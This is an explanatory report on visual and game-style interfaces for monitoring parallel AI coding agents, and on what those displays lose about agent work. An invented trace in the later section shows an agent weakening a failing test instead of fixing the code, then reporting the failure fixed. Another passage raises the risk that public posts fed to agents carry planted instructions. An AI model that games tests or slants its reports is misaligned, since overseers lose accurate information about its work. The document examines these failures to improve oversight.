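# Visual and game-style interfaces for monitoring AI agents, and whether they help people understand what agents are doing

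## What are these interfaces, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A game-style interface for AI agents shows running agents as characters or units in a game-like world. Depending on the product, the agents appear as units on a strategy-game map, clerks at desks in a pixel-art office, or figures flying through a city whose buildings stand for files. Several of these interfaces came out in 2026, mostly for people who use AI to write software. They compete with plainer dashboards, which show the state of several agents together as rows, cards or charts. Both kinds are meant to address the complaint that a person running several agents at once loses track of what each one is doing.

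An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal (a window for typed commands), files or a browser. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer needs to build a new feature in the part of a program that users see, fix a bug in the part that runs on the server, and write some missing tests. She opens three sessions (separate running instances) of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gives each session one task.

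Each session runs in a loop. The model takes in what it has so far and makes a tool call, which is a single action carried out through a tool, such as reading a file or running a test. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next action, and so on until it has a final answer or needs something from the developer. The session's trace is the ordered record of all its messages, tool calls and results. An agent can also hand off part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The feature session could start a subagent to find every place where the program sets a colour and return a list. The developer in this example divides up the work herself. Software that starts, assigns and coordinates several agents for her is called an orchestrator, and an agent can also be an orchestrator.

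In Long and colleagues' example, the agent in the bug session stops to ask for clarification, and the developer answers while the other sessions continue. When the feature session finishes, she reviews the result and asks for a dark theme. Nothing goes wrong and she notices everything on time, but real use is messier.

### Why agents are hard to follow

Part of the problem is how much agents do. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, one request from the developer led to 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. Half of all requests finished within 38 seconds, which is short enough to sit through, but one in a hundred ran for about 44 minutes or more. People presumably turn to something else during the long ones.

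While generating, models produced a median of 46.8 tokens per second in Claude Code and 33.9 in Codex (a token is a chunk of text, roughly three quarters of an English word). Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the standard source on human reading speed, pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The average adult reads English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute, and most adults fall between 175 and 300. Long and colleagues convert the average to about 5.3 tokens per second, so an agent writes six to nine times as fast as the average adult reads.

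That ratio somewhat overstates how far a reader would fall behind. Zhu and colleagues' token counts include the model's hidden reasoning, which both products encrypt in their logs, and the speeds leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. Dividing all the output tokens in the data by all the hours the agents spent on requests gives about 19 tokens per second. Hidden reasoning made up some 40% of Codex's output. If the share is similar for Claude, one working agent produces readable text at roughly twice reading speed. The gap could be larger, because this estimate leaves out tool results, such as file contents and test logs, which a careful reviewer might also want to see. Brysbaert's reading-speed figure is also for ordinary prose, and people probably read code more slowly. Whatever the exact multiple, a person who tried to read everything would fall behind a single agent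 and would have no hope of keeping up with three.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to an average of around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read at Brysbaert's rate. Output also increased with the user's apparent expertise at the task, from typically about 600 words per prompt in novice sessions to 3,200 in expert sessions.

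People skim even when they have only one agent to watch. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers at a large company in the Philippines, with experience ranging from under a year to over ten. Each used an agent called Cline to write a script that finds an Excel file in a folder and copies data from it. Cline proposes a plan, then writes and runs the code once the user approves. All four engineers paid close attention at the start, and three read carefully back through the conversation when the plan appeared. Their attention dropped once Cline began to work. Two engineers looked around the room until it produced a result or a question. Another, on seeing the output, made the remark that became the paper's title.

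Afterwards the engineers answered questions with the code out of sight. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only half could explain what the first function did. They had only checked that the Excel file looked right. Catalan and colleagues call this a greedy way of allocating attention, in which people do the easiest check that confirms the task is finished and dig deeper only if it fails. There is a case for this, since the number of functions is trivial and the one participant who spotted inconsistencies in the output went back and got them fixed. But checking the output catches only the faults that show up there, and Catalan and colleagues warn that it could miss malicious code. They suspect that the wall of text is partly to blame, and suggest that agents present their plans and reasoning as flowcharts, graphs or mind maps. This is a reasonable guess, but the study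 can't confirm it with four people, one small task and no alternative display to compare.

Running several sessions at once also makes it hard to know where to look. In mid-June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers from the researchers' own organisation at Microsoft Research, all experienced in running parallel sessions. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most stayed between two and four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had assigned small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. They had typically started a second session because they were tired of waiting for the first.

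All 14 developers described trouble keeping track of their agents. One could not remember what they had told the agent in one window after working on the details of another. Others occasionally found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question. The developers most reliably missed questions and errors, the events that most needed a quick response. They improvised ways to keep up. Ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, some watched for a spinning icon to stop, and seven kept text files recording what each session had decided and done. They often missed updates when they looked away from the screen, even briefly.

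These were heavy users at a single company, half of them research interns, and they were describing their own habits from memory. But a second group reported similar problems. Before the experiment in which Long and colleagues tested their own dashboard, 16 developers, most of them less experienced, filled in a survey. Eleven said they missed changes in an agent's status, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made a decision. Zhu and colleagues' logs are consistent with these reports. When a session was waiting for its user, the median wait was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. The logs don't record whether the developer was thinking, was away, or hadn't noticed.

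A sizeable minority of users seem to find agents tiring. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that 31% of technical users felt a higher mental load because of agents and 51% a lower one. How tired people felt had almost nothing to do with how many hours they thought they had saved. The question covered agent use in general, so the result is weak evidence about people with five sessions open.

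### From terminal tabs to game worlds

The oldest way to monitor several agents is to tile the screen. Developers ran each session in its own terminal tab, or kept several in view with tmux, a program that splits one terminal into panes. This approach is still in use. In *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, Corwin (2026) describes going from an hour a night on a single game feature in late 2025 to agents working around the clock on several computers a year later, using tmux along the way to check in.

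Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents a table of sessions as a replacement for the tabs and the tmux grid. Each row is a session and shows whether it needs input, its latest response, and when the user last dealt with it. The user can answer a waiting question from the list or open the full transcript. According to Long and colleagues, more structured dashboards had existed as research prototypes since 2024 and 2025. Their own dashboard, from the summer of 2026, uses coloured cards: blue for a running session, blinking yellow for one that needs attention, and green for one that reports it has finished.

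Interfaces set in game worlds appeared at around the same time. In February 2026, Salomon's talk *AgentCraft* (2026) presented a tool of the same name, modelled on real-time strategy games, in which a player directs many units at once on a map, without turns. Each unit in AgentCraft is a live coding session. In March, a developer in Berlin demonstrated an interface that shows files as a city, with directories as districts and agents that fly through the scene as they read and edit, according to a listing for AI Tinkerers' *An RTS-Style Interface for AI Agents and Codebases* (2026). By June, Belshaw had put a strategy-game view of his agents on an iPad beside his computer, building on an open project called Age of Agents, as he describes in *Watching a game simulation* (2026). Offices are another common setting. The Office, an add-on for Claude Code, seats agents at desks grouped by project,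 and TokenBar's *Pixel Agents* does something similar in a Mac app.

Some game-style interfaces also have ordinary dashboard features, so the two categories overlap. The Office has a bar above its desks that counts how many agents are working and how many need the user. TokenBar has a sidebar next to its office, with a filter that brings waiting projects to the front. When users find these products helpful, most of the help may come from the bar or sidebar, which would work just as well without the characters.

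### What a good display would have to do

Legibility is how easily a person can tell from a display what an agent is doing and why. Oversight is watching an agent's work closely enough to judge it and correct it when needed. Legibility helps with oversight but doesn't guarantee it, since a person can see that an agent is editing the login code without knowing whether the edit is good. Few people attempt full review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. A display would be useful even if it only helped people choose the right things to spot-check.

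The usual way to break this down comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the idea of situation awareness in work on aircraft pilots and set out its standard version in 1995. That version has three levels, which the example of the developer with three sessions can illustrate.

Perception is noticing what is happening. For example, the developer sees that the test-writing session has stopped with a question for her to answer, or that it has run the same test six times.

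Comprehension is understanding what it means. She works out that the test keeps failing because the bug-fixing session has changed a function that the test relies on, not because the test-writing agent is stuck on a hard problem.

Projection means predicting what will happen next. She realises that if she leaves both sessions running, the test-writing agent will probably adjust its test until it passes on the half-repaired code, and the finished test will then count the buggy behaviour as correct. So she pauses the test-writing session until the fix is done.

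A blinking card or an idle unit on a map can clearly help with perception, but it doesn't give the viewer what they need for comprehension or projection. In this example, comprehension requires two traces and some knowledge of how the program fits together, and projection requires a sense of how agents behave under pressure to pass a test.

### The three claims

The people who make and use game-style interfaces make three claims for them. One is that the displays show what agents are doing. The Office is presented as showing who is doing what, and TokenBar's characters write, read and work as the activity in their sessions changes. In Endsley's terms, this is certainly a claim about perception. Whether the displays also support comprehension depends on how much of the trace the pictures keep.

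These interfaces are also meant to let one person direct more agents. This is the main argument for AgentCraft, which Salomon describes as a way to scale up to many agents with less mental overload. AI Engineer (2026), a conference where Salomon also spoke, summarises the reasoning: people are now the bottleneck, players of strategy games routinely manage dozens of units while dividing their attention, and those habits might carry over to agents. The argument depends on agents being like game units, but a unit does one of a few simple things and the player can see at once whether it worked, while a coding agent can work for half an hour on the wrong idea.

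The last is that they make watching pleasant enough to keep up. TokenBar advertises "a little pixel personality", and the summary of Belshaw's note calls the game view less distracting than watching raw text. In Catalan and colleagues' study, two of the four engineers looked around the room instead of at the agent's running output in front of them. A small animated office would be useful if it kept people like them watching and they learned more from it than that the agent was busy.

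## How does AgentCraft turn agent work into a strategy game?

AgentCraft's maker, Ido Salomon, is a software architect who helped develop a secure browser for companies. According to AI Engineer's *Ido Salomon*, he also co-created MCP Apps, a standard for embedding interactive applications in AI assistants. He presented AgentCraft at three conferences, in February, April and June 2026, and his account of what it could do for people changed over that time.

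Salomon began his February talk with the temptation to run a hundred agents because one is so useful. He gave the example of a person with 25 agents, who ends up thinking about the agents instead of the software. Each new agent gives that person more steering to do, more questions to answer and more finished work to review. In London in April, Salomon called this person the bottleneck.

Other heavy users agree about the bottleneck. Peter Steinberger, a developer who had recently joined OpenAI, spoke at the same San Francisco conference as Salomon in June. Allsopp (2026) reports in *What the Main Stage said* that Steinberger had believed he was orchestrating his agents when he was just checking on one after another. He was now short of attention, which he couldn't buy more of. His remedy was "better loops", meaning setups in which agents carry on without a person prompting every step, whereas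 Salomon's first remedy was to make the person faster.

Salomon argues that a good orchestrator has to let people start tasks, monitor them and step in while they run, and that real-time strategy games have perfected all three. He therefore expects players to have the skills already. AgentCraft's README, the introductory document that comes with the software, makes a bolder pitch. The copy on Pkg Stats' *@idosal/agentcraft* advertises an interface "that made managing 200 units possible", referring to units in a game. Neither the README nor Salomon offers any test of whether good players are better at directing agents.

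### Heroes, buildings and rooms

The user starts AgentCraft with one command in a software project's folder, and it opens in a web browser. The map imitates Warcraft III, a strategy game from 2002. Each hero represents a live agent session, and each peon (the game's labourer) represents a subagent. AgentCraft can detect sessions already open in a terminal, and the user can summon new ones from the map. An early release supported only Claude Code, but Salomon was also naming Cursor, Codex and OpenClaw by April. A hero may answer "At your command", but it is the same agent that the user would have in a terminal and takes the same prompts, as text, speech or images.

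According to the README, uninstalling AgentCraft removes its hooks, small scripts that an agent runs automatically at set moments, such as after a tool call. These hooks presumably supply the reports that move the heroes.

Buildings in AgentCraft stand for functions. The user switches plugins and skills on or off in the war factory and installs new skills from an online marketplace at the blacksmith. (A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.) The user can also open a terminal and Git, the standard program for recording versions of code, without leaving the map. The buildings work like menu entries, so they mostly help people who already expect to find functions presented as buildings.

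The mission panel beside the map is an ordinary dashboard. It lists each agent's task, the last thing it did and what it is doing now, under tabs that show how many agents are waiting for the user, working or idle.

The map represents the project's file system. Directories are areas of terrain, files are rooms, and a hero's position shows which file or directory its agent is working on. From the map, the user can open a change list, which shows what happened in a file, which agent did it and when. AgentCraft can keep this record because it orchestrates the agents and can trace each edit to a session. Salomon uses the same record for a heat map, which highlights the places where several agents have been active.

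The last feature AgentCraft takes from strategy games is a shortcut for jumping between trouble spots without searching the map. In his June talk, *We're the bottleneck, but we don't have to be*, Salomon (2026) showed that pressing the space bar takes the user to the nearest agent that needs attention, usually because it has a question or needs a plan approved. He compared this to games including Civilization, in which players take turns and the world stands still until they move. The comparison fits a blocked agent, which loses time but does no harm while it waits. An agent that is breaking something is more like a battle in a real-time game, which continues whether or not the player acts, and the agent may never ask for attention.

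### Two agents in one file

Suppose a developer runs an online shop and starts three agents. One adds discount codes, another fixes receipts whose lines don't add up to the total, and the third writes tests for the login page. The discount and receipt agents both need to edit pricing.py, which calculates the cost of an order. Meanwhile, the login agent stops to ask how many failed attempts should lock an account.

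According to the README, summoned agents work in the project folder and each hero "operates independently". The discount and receipt agents would therefore edit the same copy of the file unless the developer arranged otherwise.

| View | What the developer sees | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mission panel | Two agents are working and the login agent is awaiting an answer | Whether the two working agents affect each other |
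| Map | Two heroes are in the room for pricing.py and one is elsewhere | What each agent is changing there |
| Change list | The discount agent edited pricing.py at 10:02 and the receipt agent at 10:05 | Whether the two edits work together |
| Heat map | pricing.py stands out as a busy file | Whether the overlap does any harm |
| Space bar | The view jumps to the login agent | Everything about pricing.py |

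The map makes the overlap easier to notice, because two figures in one room stand out more than two lines in a panel that mention the same file. But the space bar, the fastest control, takes her away from the problem, because only the login agent has a question. A developer who relied on the space bar all morning could answer every request promptly and still miss the overlap.

If she does notice it, she still has to read the code. Suppose the receipt agent makes the program round every line to the nearest cent before adding the lines up. The discount agent prints the reduced price on each line, but takes the discount off the total. A customer uses a 10% code to buy six items at $1.99, each on its own line. Each line shows $1.79, and six of those make $10.74. Taking 10% off $11.94 gives $10.746, which rounds to $10.75. The printed lines and the total differ by a cent again, although both edits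 are intact and each looks reasonable alone. The change list leads her to the right two edits, but no view shows that they conflict.

Agents can also interfere with each other without working on the same file, as in the earlier example of the bug-fixing and test-writing sessions. If the changed function and the test are in different files, the two heroes stand in different rooms and the heat map shows no overlap.

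Salomon suggests that the heat map could help prevent collisions as well as reveal them, but he doesn't explain how. An unsigned FAQ accompanying his February talk lists "dynamic conflict resolution" as a feature, also without describing a method. AgentCraft could lock a file while one agent edits it, which would be safe but would make the other agent wait. Or it could give each agent its own copy of the project and merge the copies later, as developers often do with Git. That would stop agents from overwriting each other, but Git might well merge the two pricing edits without a warning if they were on different lines.

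### More agents, but not for long

In its programme for the London conference, AI Engineer said Salomon would explore how to "raise the ceiling" of what people and agents can do together without burning out. Salomon said that in his own use, cycling quickly between blocked agents let him run more of them in parallel, but only for a short time. He still had to hold several ideas in his head at once, and eventually he got tired.

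By June he was more critical of the close-up view. He said it was exhausting to track which files and tools the agents were using, even when he could see everything. There was too much to keep in mind, and he couldn't do 20 things at once. He didn't say how many agents he had managed or for how long. This is one person's recollection, but it is more credible because he had every reason to say that his product solved the problem.

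The result makes sense because the shortcut only saves the time spent looking for the stuck agent. The user still has to remember what that agent was doing, understand the question and think of a good answer, then do the same for the next agent. Less searching brings these difficult parts closer together, so the user needs fewer interruptions to get relief.

### From watching to planning and review

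Someone with 20 agents soon runs out of jobs to give them, so Salomon first had agents search the code for useful work, such as adding tests or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). These jobs appear as quests, and an agent starts on one when the user clicks to accept it. Quests keep the agents busy but make supervision harder, because each one the user accepts puts another agent to work that they have to look after.

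Campaigns are meant to fix that. The user gives AgentCraft a broad goal, and it starts a container, an isolated environment where the agents can work. The agents break the goal into tasks and present a plan to the user. A campaign orchestrator then takes over supervision while they carry out the plan, so the user can focus on the plan and the results.

Salomon is willing to let agents explore more freely in a campaign because the container separates them from the rest of the machine. That limits the damage they can do, but it doesn't improve the code they write. In June, he didn't say when the orchestrator would call the user back, or how it would notice that one of its agents had misunderstood the goal. A long run requires such judgements, and in a campaign another agent makes most of them.

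Salomon has pushed the idea further with a daily job that scans Twitter for interesting features and builds them. He then picks the ones he wants. He says it helped him add some features quickly. The job also feeds strangers' posts into the agents' work, and a malicious post could contain instructions aimed at the agents. Salomon himself complained about the queue of pull requests (proposed changes waiting for approval) that these jobs produced.

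So the bottleneck had moved to review. In June, Salomon said that even five pieces of work were very hard to review at the same time. His answer is a review bundle for each piece, which contains the changes, the reasons for them, the tasks involved, and screenshots and videos of the result. The user can go through the changes file by file or look only at the screenshots and videos. Salomon also suggests having agents build several versions of a feature and choosing the best. In April he used ten versions as an illustration and asked how much effort a detailed plan would then deserve. This approach saves effort only if comparing the ten versions takes less work than writing one good plan.

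Pictures help most when the result is visual, such as a new page layout. They would be little help in finding the shop's missing cent. A screenshot of the checkout would show a discount, a total of $10.75 and nothing obviously wrong, and the developer would have to add up six prices to find the error. The engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study checked their work in a similar way when they looked over the finished spreadsheet and moved on. A review bundle makes looking over a result quicker and more pleasant, so people may do more of that and less reading.

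Whether that matters depends on how much of the code people still need to read, and speakers at the San Francisco conference disagreed about this. Allsopp quotes Dex Horthy of HumanLayer as saying that developers are stuck reading it for now. Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind predicted that within a year nobody would look at it. Mike Krieger of Anthropic said that review still held up his company because people struggled to understand what they were building at all, and that 2,000 lines of code just looked like code to him. If Schillings is right, screenshots and a list of reasons might be most of what a reviewer needs. If the problem is understanding, as Krieger says, the reasons matter more than the screenshots, and the user has to be able to trust them even though they presumably come from the agents whose work is under review.

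### Other people on the map

AgentCraft also lets colleagues work together in a room, where the host approves requests to join. In the June demonstration, Salomon's wife, a product designer, joined his room, and her agents appeared on his map. When her agent starts designing a page, he can wait for it to finish or have his own agents build on the unfinished design while she continues. Each person can also prompt the other's agents.

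He added the shared workspace because the person who started a piece of work may not be the best one to review it. For example, a designer will probably judge a page better than an engineer can from a video. Sharing the workspace also gives him more reviewers, which nothing else in AgentCraft does.

People and agents in a room share a chat as well. In Salomon's example, an agent announces that it is starting a task and a person replies that they are working on it too. The agent can take the reply into account in its next action. In the shop, such a message from the discount agent might have led the receipt agent to check how discounts would work. But this only works if one agent posts the right message and another acts on it, and nothing stops them both from editing the file anyway. In June, Salomon said that people in a room don't have to use Git to pass work along. That makes handovers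 quicker, but developers usually discover during Git's merge step that two people have changed the same lines.

According to the README, AgentCraft runs entirely on the user's own machine, and code and prompts never leave it. This can hardly be true of a shared room that a colleague joins from another computer, though it is easy to believe of a single user's map.

### What is the map for, then?

The file map is most useful while agents are working, but campaigns are designed so that the user doesn't have to watch them work, and the user may never need the map if a campaign goes well.

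The map could still help with review. In the shop, a record that two agents had changed pricing.py would be a good reason to read that file line by line and skim the others. This may be the best use of the heat map, because it helps people choose which files to read carefully when they can't read them all that way. A list of files sorted by the number of agents that changed them would also do this, without the terrain.

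In shared rooms, colleagues who haven't planned their work together may also want to check the map to see who is working where before they start. The map could help a user step in when a campaign goes wrong, although someone who hasn't been watching would first have to catch up on what the agents had done.

It may also attract new people. Describing feedback on AgentCraft in June, Salomon said power users were doing more, but he was more taken with the newcomers. One person's children now used it all the time to direct agents, which they hadn't done before. Another user, who had flunked out of college through playing StarCraft, was now getting work done with AgentCraft. These are stories users told the product's maker. Salomon reports no user study, so there is no count of how many people kept using AgentCraft, no comparison with a plain list of sessions, and no measure of whether anyone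 caught more mistakes. In London he called it new and experimental and invited people to try it and tell him what needed changing.

Salomon's next experiment, an early draft with the working title Loopers, keeps the playfulness but drops much of the detail. It is for people who would find a Warcraft-style screen daunting or don't care which files an agent is using. Salomon compares it to a mobile game. Users have a few projects to return to, where they give a prompt, get a result, and can look at how the work was done if they want to. AI Engineer describes the experiment as a question of how much of AgentCraft's machinery a new user should need to see. Salomon expects the answer to vary by person and wants the display to be customisable. For newcomers, at least, he now seems to care more about making a game they want to come back to than about showing where every agent is working.

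## How does the record of an agent's work become a picture, and what is lost?

A strategy-game map and a plain table of agent sessions are produced from the same data in much the same way. Software captures events from the agent, converts them to a common format, works out what state the session is in, and often writes a short summary. The two displays look different only because of the last step, drawing. Every step loses some information, and following one example through all of them is the easiest way to see what is lost.

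The trace below is invented. An online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but a mistake in its code makes customers who spend exactly $50 pay for shipping. One of the shop's 12 tests fails because of this, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug.

| Time | Event | Tool | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Developer's request | None | "The free-shipping test is failing. Please fix the bug." |
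| 0:05 | Agent runs the tests | Terminal | 11 pass and 1 fails, because a $50 order pays $4.99 for shipping |
| 0:20 | Agent reads test_shipping.py | Read | The test expects a $50 order to ship free |
| 0:25 | Agent reads shipping.py | Read | The code gives free shipping only above $50 |
| 0:31 | Agent reads policy.md | Read | "Free shipping on orders of $50 or more" |
| 0:52 | Agent edits test_shipping.py | Edit | The order in the test goes from $50 to $60 |
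| 0:58 | Agent runs the tests | Terminal | All 12 pass |
| 1:10 | Agent's final message | None | "I fixed the free-shipping failure. All 12 tests pass." |

The agent weakened the test instead of fixing the code. Customers who spend exactly $50 still pay for shipping, and no test will now catch it. Adding one character in shipping.py, to turn "more than 50" into "50 or more", would have fixed the bug. The final message is misleading but not quite false, since the failure did go away.

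### Capturing and converting events

Displays get their events from hooks, saved traces or the terminal. Hooks are small scripts, like the ones AgentCraft installs. According to Anthropic, they can run when a session starts or ends, when the user sends a prompt, when the agent finishes its turn, and before and after almost every tool call. Each hook receives the details of the event in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. When the agent edits the shop's test, a hook would get the file's name and the edit. Hooks also run inside subagents. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, so a display built on hooks could be used to stop an agent as well as monitor it.

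Claude Code and Codex also save each session's trace to disk as they go, and many displays just read those files. *Age of Agents* does this, and so does Pixel Agents, a free extension for the code editor VS Code (not the TokenBar office of the same name). According to Pixel Agents' developer notes, an attempt to use hooks failed, partly because Claude Code loaded them only at startup. Reading files doesn't disturb the agent, but it gives the display no way to intervene.

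The remaining option is to read the agents' terminal output. Alcala's *Command Center for AI Coding Agents (Claude Code + Codex)* describes Tide Commander, a strategy-game display that starts the agents itself and reads the events they print. Other tools read the text a person would see on screen. Batty's *watcher.rs*, for example, copies the text in each tmux pane at intervals and checks it for changes. It also checks the saved traces, because old text left in a pane can produce a wrong result.

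Claude Code and Codex write their traces in different formats, so a display that supports both has to convert them. The small program *clawgs* turns both into short JSON records in a common format. This conversion can cause the first serious loss of information. A converted record of the shop edit might keep the time, session, tool and file name but omit the change from $50 to $60, the only direct evidence that the agent had weakened the test. Most displays still link to the full trace, but the user needs a reason to open it.

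### Working out the state

Next, the software has to determine whether the session is working, waiting, stuck or done. This is easy for Claude Code's agent view, because the program that runs the session also reports its state. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* lists six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped. Displays from other developers usually have to infer the state from what the agent has written, but an agent that has written nothing for two minutes may be thinking, running a slow test, waiting for permission or frozen.

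tristan666666, in *How Agent Island Detects Claude Code and Codex Session State*, gives unusually exact rules for this. Agent Island puts a logo for Claude and another for Codex at the top of a MacBook's screen, and it checks the session files every six seconds. If a file has changed in the last 18 seconds, the session is working. If the trace ends with a marker for a finished turn, the logo spins for up to 20 minutes to tell the user that it is their turn. If a session stops in the middle of a turn and writes nothing for five minutes, it counts as stalled and the logo turns red. After 15 minutes it counts as idle instead.

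These sensible rules would still give the wrong signal in some ordinary situations. A test run that added nothing to the trace for six minutes would turn the logo red. A request for permission comes in the middle of a turn, so it would probably show up as a stall only after five minutes, although the user could have answered it straight away. A session that froze in the evening would look idle by morning. The signal for a finished turn also disappears after 20 minutes, although one wait in ten in Zhu and colleagues' logs lasted longer. Changing the limits would mostly replace these mistakes with others. A two-minute limit, for example, would catch frozen sessions sooner but raise more false alarms.

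Agent Island also uses a single logo for all of a user's Claude sessions, which shows the most urgent state among them. A stalled session can therefore hide one that is waiting for an answer.

Pixel Agents has similar trouble. According to its developer notes, Claude Code writes a reliable end-of-turn marker for about 98% of turns in which the agent uses tools, but never for turns that consist only of text. For those, the extension waits for five seconds of silence. This guesswork "often misfires", according to its README. A user of another tracker, Seam, reported in *Coding agent tracking does not properly recognize active state* that the working state usually didn't appear for Claude Code, and lasted no more than a second when it did.

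botctl's *Classifier*, which sorts terminal screens into states, has one called Unknown for when the screen doesn't settle the matter. That is useful to know, but a game has no natural way to draw it. A character has to stand somewhere and do something, and whatever it does will look like a fact about the agent.

Some of the guesswork may no longer be necessary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now has a command that gives other programs the state of its sessions. A session counts as blocked only if it can't continue without the user, and as done if it has finished its turn and is ready for a new instruction.

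Even an accurate state wouldn't show whether the work was any good. *Status Detection*, the documentation for a similar tool, defines "stuck" as a long period without activity. Under that definition, an agent running the same failing test for the tenth time counts as working because it is active. In the shop, the agent worked for about a minute and finished. A display could get every state right, and agent view would give the agent the green icon for a task that ended successfully.

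### Summarising the work

Agent view gives each session one line of text. A model from Haiku, Anthropic's range of small, cheap models, writes the line when a turn ends and rewrites it every few minutes during a long turn. Between rewrites, the row shows text from the session's recent output, updated at most once every 15 seconds. The shop's agent ran the test six seconds after editing it, and that interval could easily fall between two updates.

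Much of the agent's record has to be left out. A typical row in the documentation's sample table has about five words, such as "Opened PR with collision fix" (PR means pull request).

The source of those five words matters more than their number. Anthropic describes a working row as showing "what the session says it's doing". Claude also ends each job with a report on what it did and where the work is, and a summary of that report will repeat any slant in it. The shop's row would probably read something like "result: free-shipping failure fixed, all 12 tests pass". The summary might mention the weakened test if the summarising model's input included the edit, but the documentation doesn't describe any check of the agent's account against its actions.

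Agent view offers a second signal. If the agent opens a pull request, the pull request's number appears on the row and turns green once the automated checks pass and no review is blocking it. Anthropic advises users to review and merge it at that point. But if the shop's automated checks are those same 12 tests, the weakened test helps turn the number green. The agent's report and the green number then both depend on the same bad edit, although they look like independent evidence.

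Tide Commander can have one agent report to the user on the work of others. A "boss" agent hands out tasks and summarises the progress of the agents under it, and a supervisor writes a summary whenever an agent finishes. Alcala doesn't explain whether these summaries draw on the traces or on the agents' own messages. If they draw on the messages, the user is reading a summary of what the agents said about their own work.

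### Deciding where a character goes

Game-style displays also have to give each agent a location. In *Age of Agents*, each session is a settler who walks out of a castle with the user's prompt as its task. The settler then goes to a place that matches the tool in use, such as the forge for edits, the mage tower for web research, or the mine for the terminal. When the agent is waiting, the settler rests. Clicking on a settler opens a panel with the task, the current tool and recent actions.

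Pixel Agents has only two working poses, typing and reading. According to its developer notes, a character types when its agent is writing or editing a file, running a terminal command or starting a subtask, and reads when the agent is opening files, searching them or fetching web pages. When the agent finishes its turn, a green tick appears above the character for two seconds, which a user could easily take to mean that the work is correct.

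Other displays emphasize tools less. The Office groups work by project, and its weekly view gives each project a floor with a sign showing that week's agent-time. In Agency HQ, an agent's location depends on its status. According to Implexa's *agency hq*, active agents are in the office, idle ones are in the kitchen or game room, and offline ones are in the rest room.

In Tide Commander, users draw areas on the battlefield and group their agents by project. They also choose each agent's class, which determines its 3D model, instructions and skills. The buildings represent real infrastructure, such as a server with its live processor and memory use, so here the scenery conveys as much information as the characters.

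Like AgentCraft's map, the city from the Berlin talk that AI Tinkerers listed is organized by file. Squad, which may be the same app, has a nearly identical description. *Agentis* works similarly and adds an island for each repository, which holds a project's code.

These choices determine whether the shop's developer could see anything odd. The table compares the edit the agent made with the one it should have made.

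| Display | Agent weakens the test | Agent fixes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Agents | Settler at the forge | Settler at the forge |
| Pixel Agents | Character typing | Character typing |
| The Office | Character at a desk in the shop's group | Character at a desk in the shop's group |
| Agency HQ | Character in the office | Character in the office |
| Tide Commander | Character working in the shop's area | Character working in the shop's area |
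| Codebase as a city | Character at the building for test_shipping.py | Character at the building for shipping.py |

Only the city draws the two edits differently. Even there, the developer has to be watching during the few seconds when the difference is visible, unless the city leaves a mark on buildings that have changed.

A settler at the forge shows which tool the agent is using, but not why, so a viewer can't conclude from it that the agent is fixing the bug. Terminal use is even easier to misread, because agents use the terminal for almost everything. Running tests, deleting a folder and installing software would all send the settler to the mine. An agent can also edit files with a terminal command, so it could weaken the test while its settler was in the mine, apparently running tests.

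The scenery can also mislead. Age of Agents turns tokens into a harvest that fills a storehouse, so an agent that struggles for an hour brings in more than one that finds the bug at once. Tide Commander instead shows text as using up a limited supply. Its "mana bar" shows how much of an agent's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) has been used, and Alcala uses it to judge when to start a fresh session.

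Some of the activity on screen has nothing to do with the agents' work. Idle characters in Pixel Agents wander at random, and Agency HQ makes up the chat between its characters. Regular users will learn to ignore this, but a newcomer might think that two chatting characters are coordinating their work.

Game-style displays have one advantage over agent view. Age of Agents and Pixel Agents both draw subagents as separate figures. Agent view doesn't give subagents their own rows, so if one had weakened the shop's test, the user would see only the row for the session that started it.

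### Goals and graphs

Two research prototypes leave out the characters and draw the structure of the work. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, presents an interface that splits a request into a tree of goals. For a trip to San Francisco, the top-level goals are the flight, the hotel and the itinerary, and the user can correct them before the agents start. Each goal comes with conditions that a program can check. Hard conditions are essential and soft ones are preferences. As the agents work, OrchVis reports whether they have achieved each goal, along with a satisfaction score:

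S = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions)

The number λ sets how much the soft conditions count, and Zhou doesn't give it a value. Suppose the shop's developer sets two hard conditions, that the failing test passes and that the other 11 still pass, and one soft condition, that the change is small. The agent that weakened the test meets all three and scores 1 + λ, the maximum. The goal tree exposes a trick like this only if someone anticipated it. With a third hard condition, that the agent leaves the tests alone, the score would have been 2/3 + λ.

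The score can also rank an agent that breaks a hard condition above one that meets all three. An agent that meets all three with a large change scores 1, because it misses the soft condition, while the agent that broke a hard condition scores more than 1 whenever λ is above 1/3. Anyone who checks the separate yes-or-no report for each goal should not be misled by this.

Zhou argues that an interface should hide steps once the agents achieve a goal, because people look at the outcome first and examine the process only when something seems wrong. The engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study did this. In the shop, though, the outcome looks right, and the problem is in the steps the interface would hide. Zhou had not yet tested OrchVis with users.

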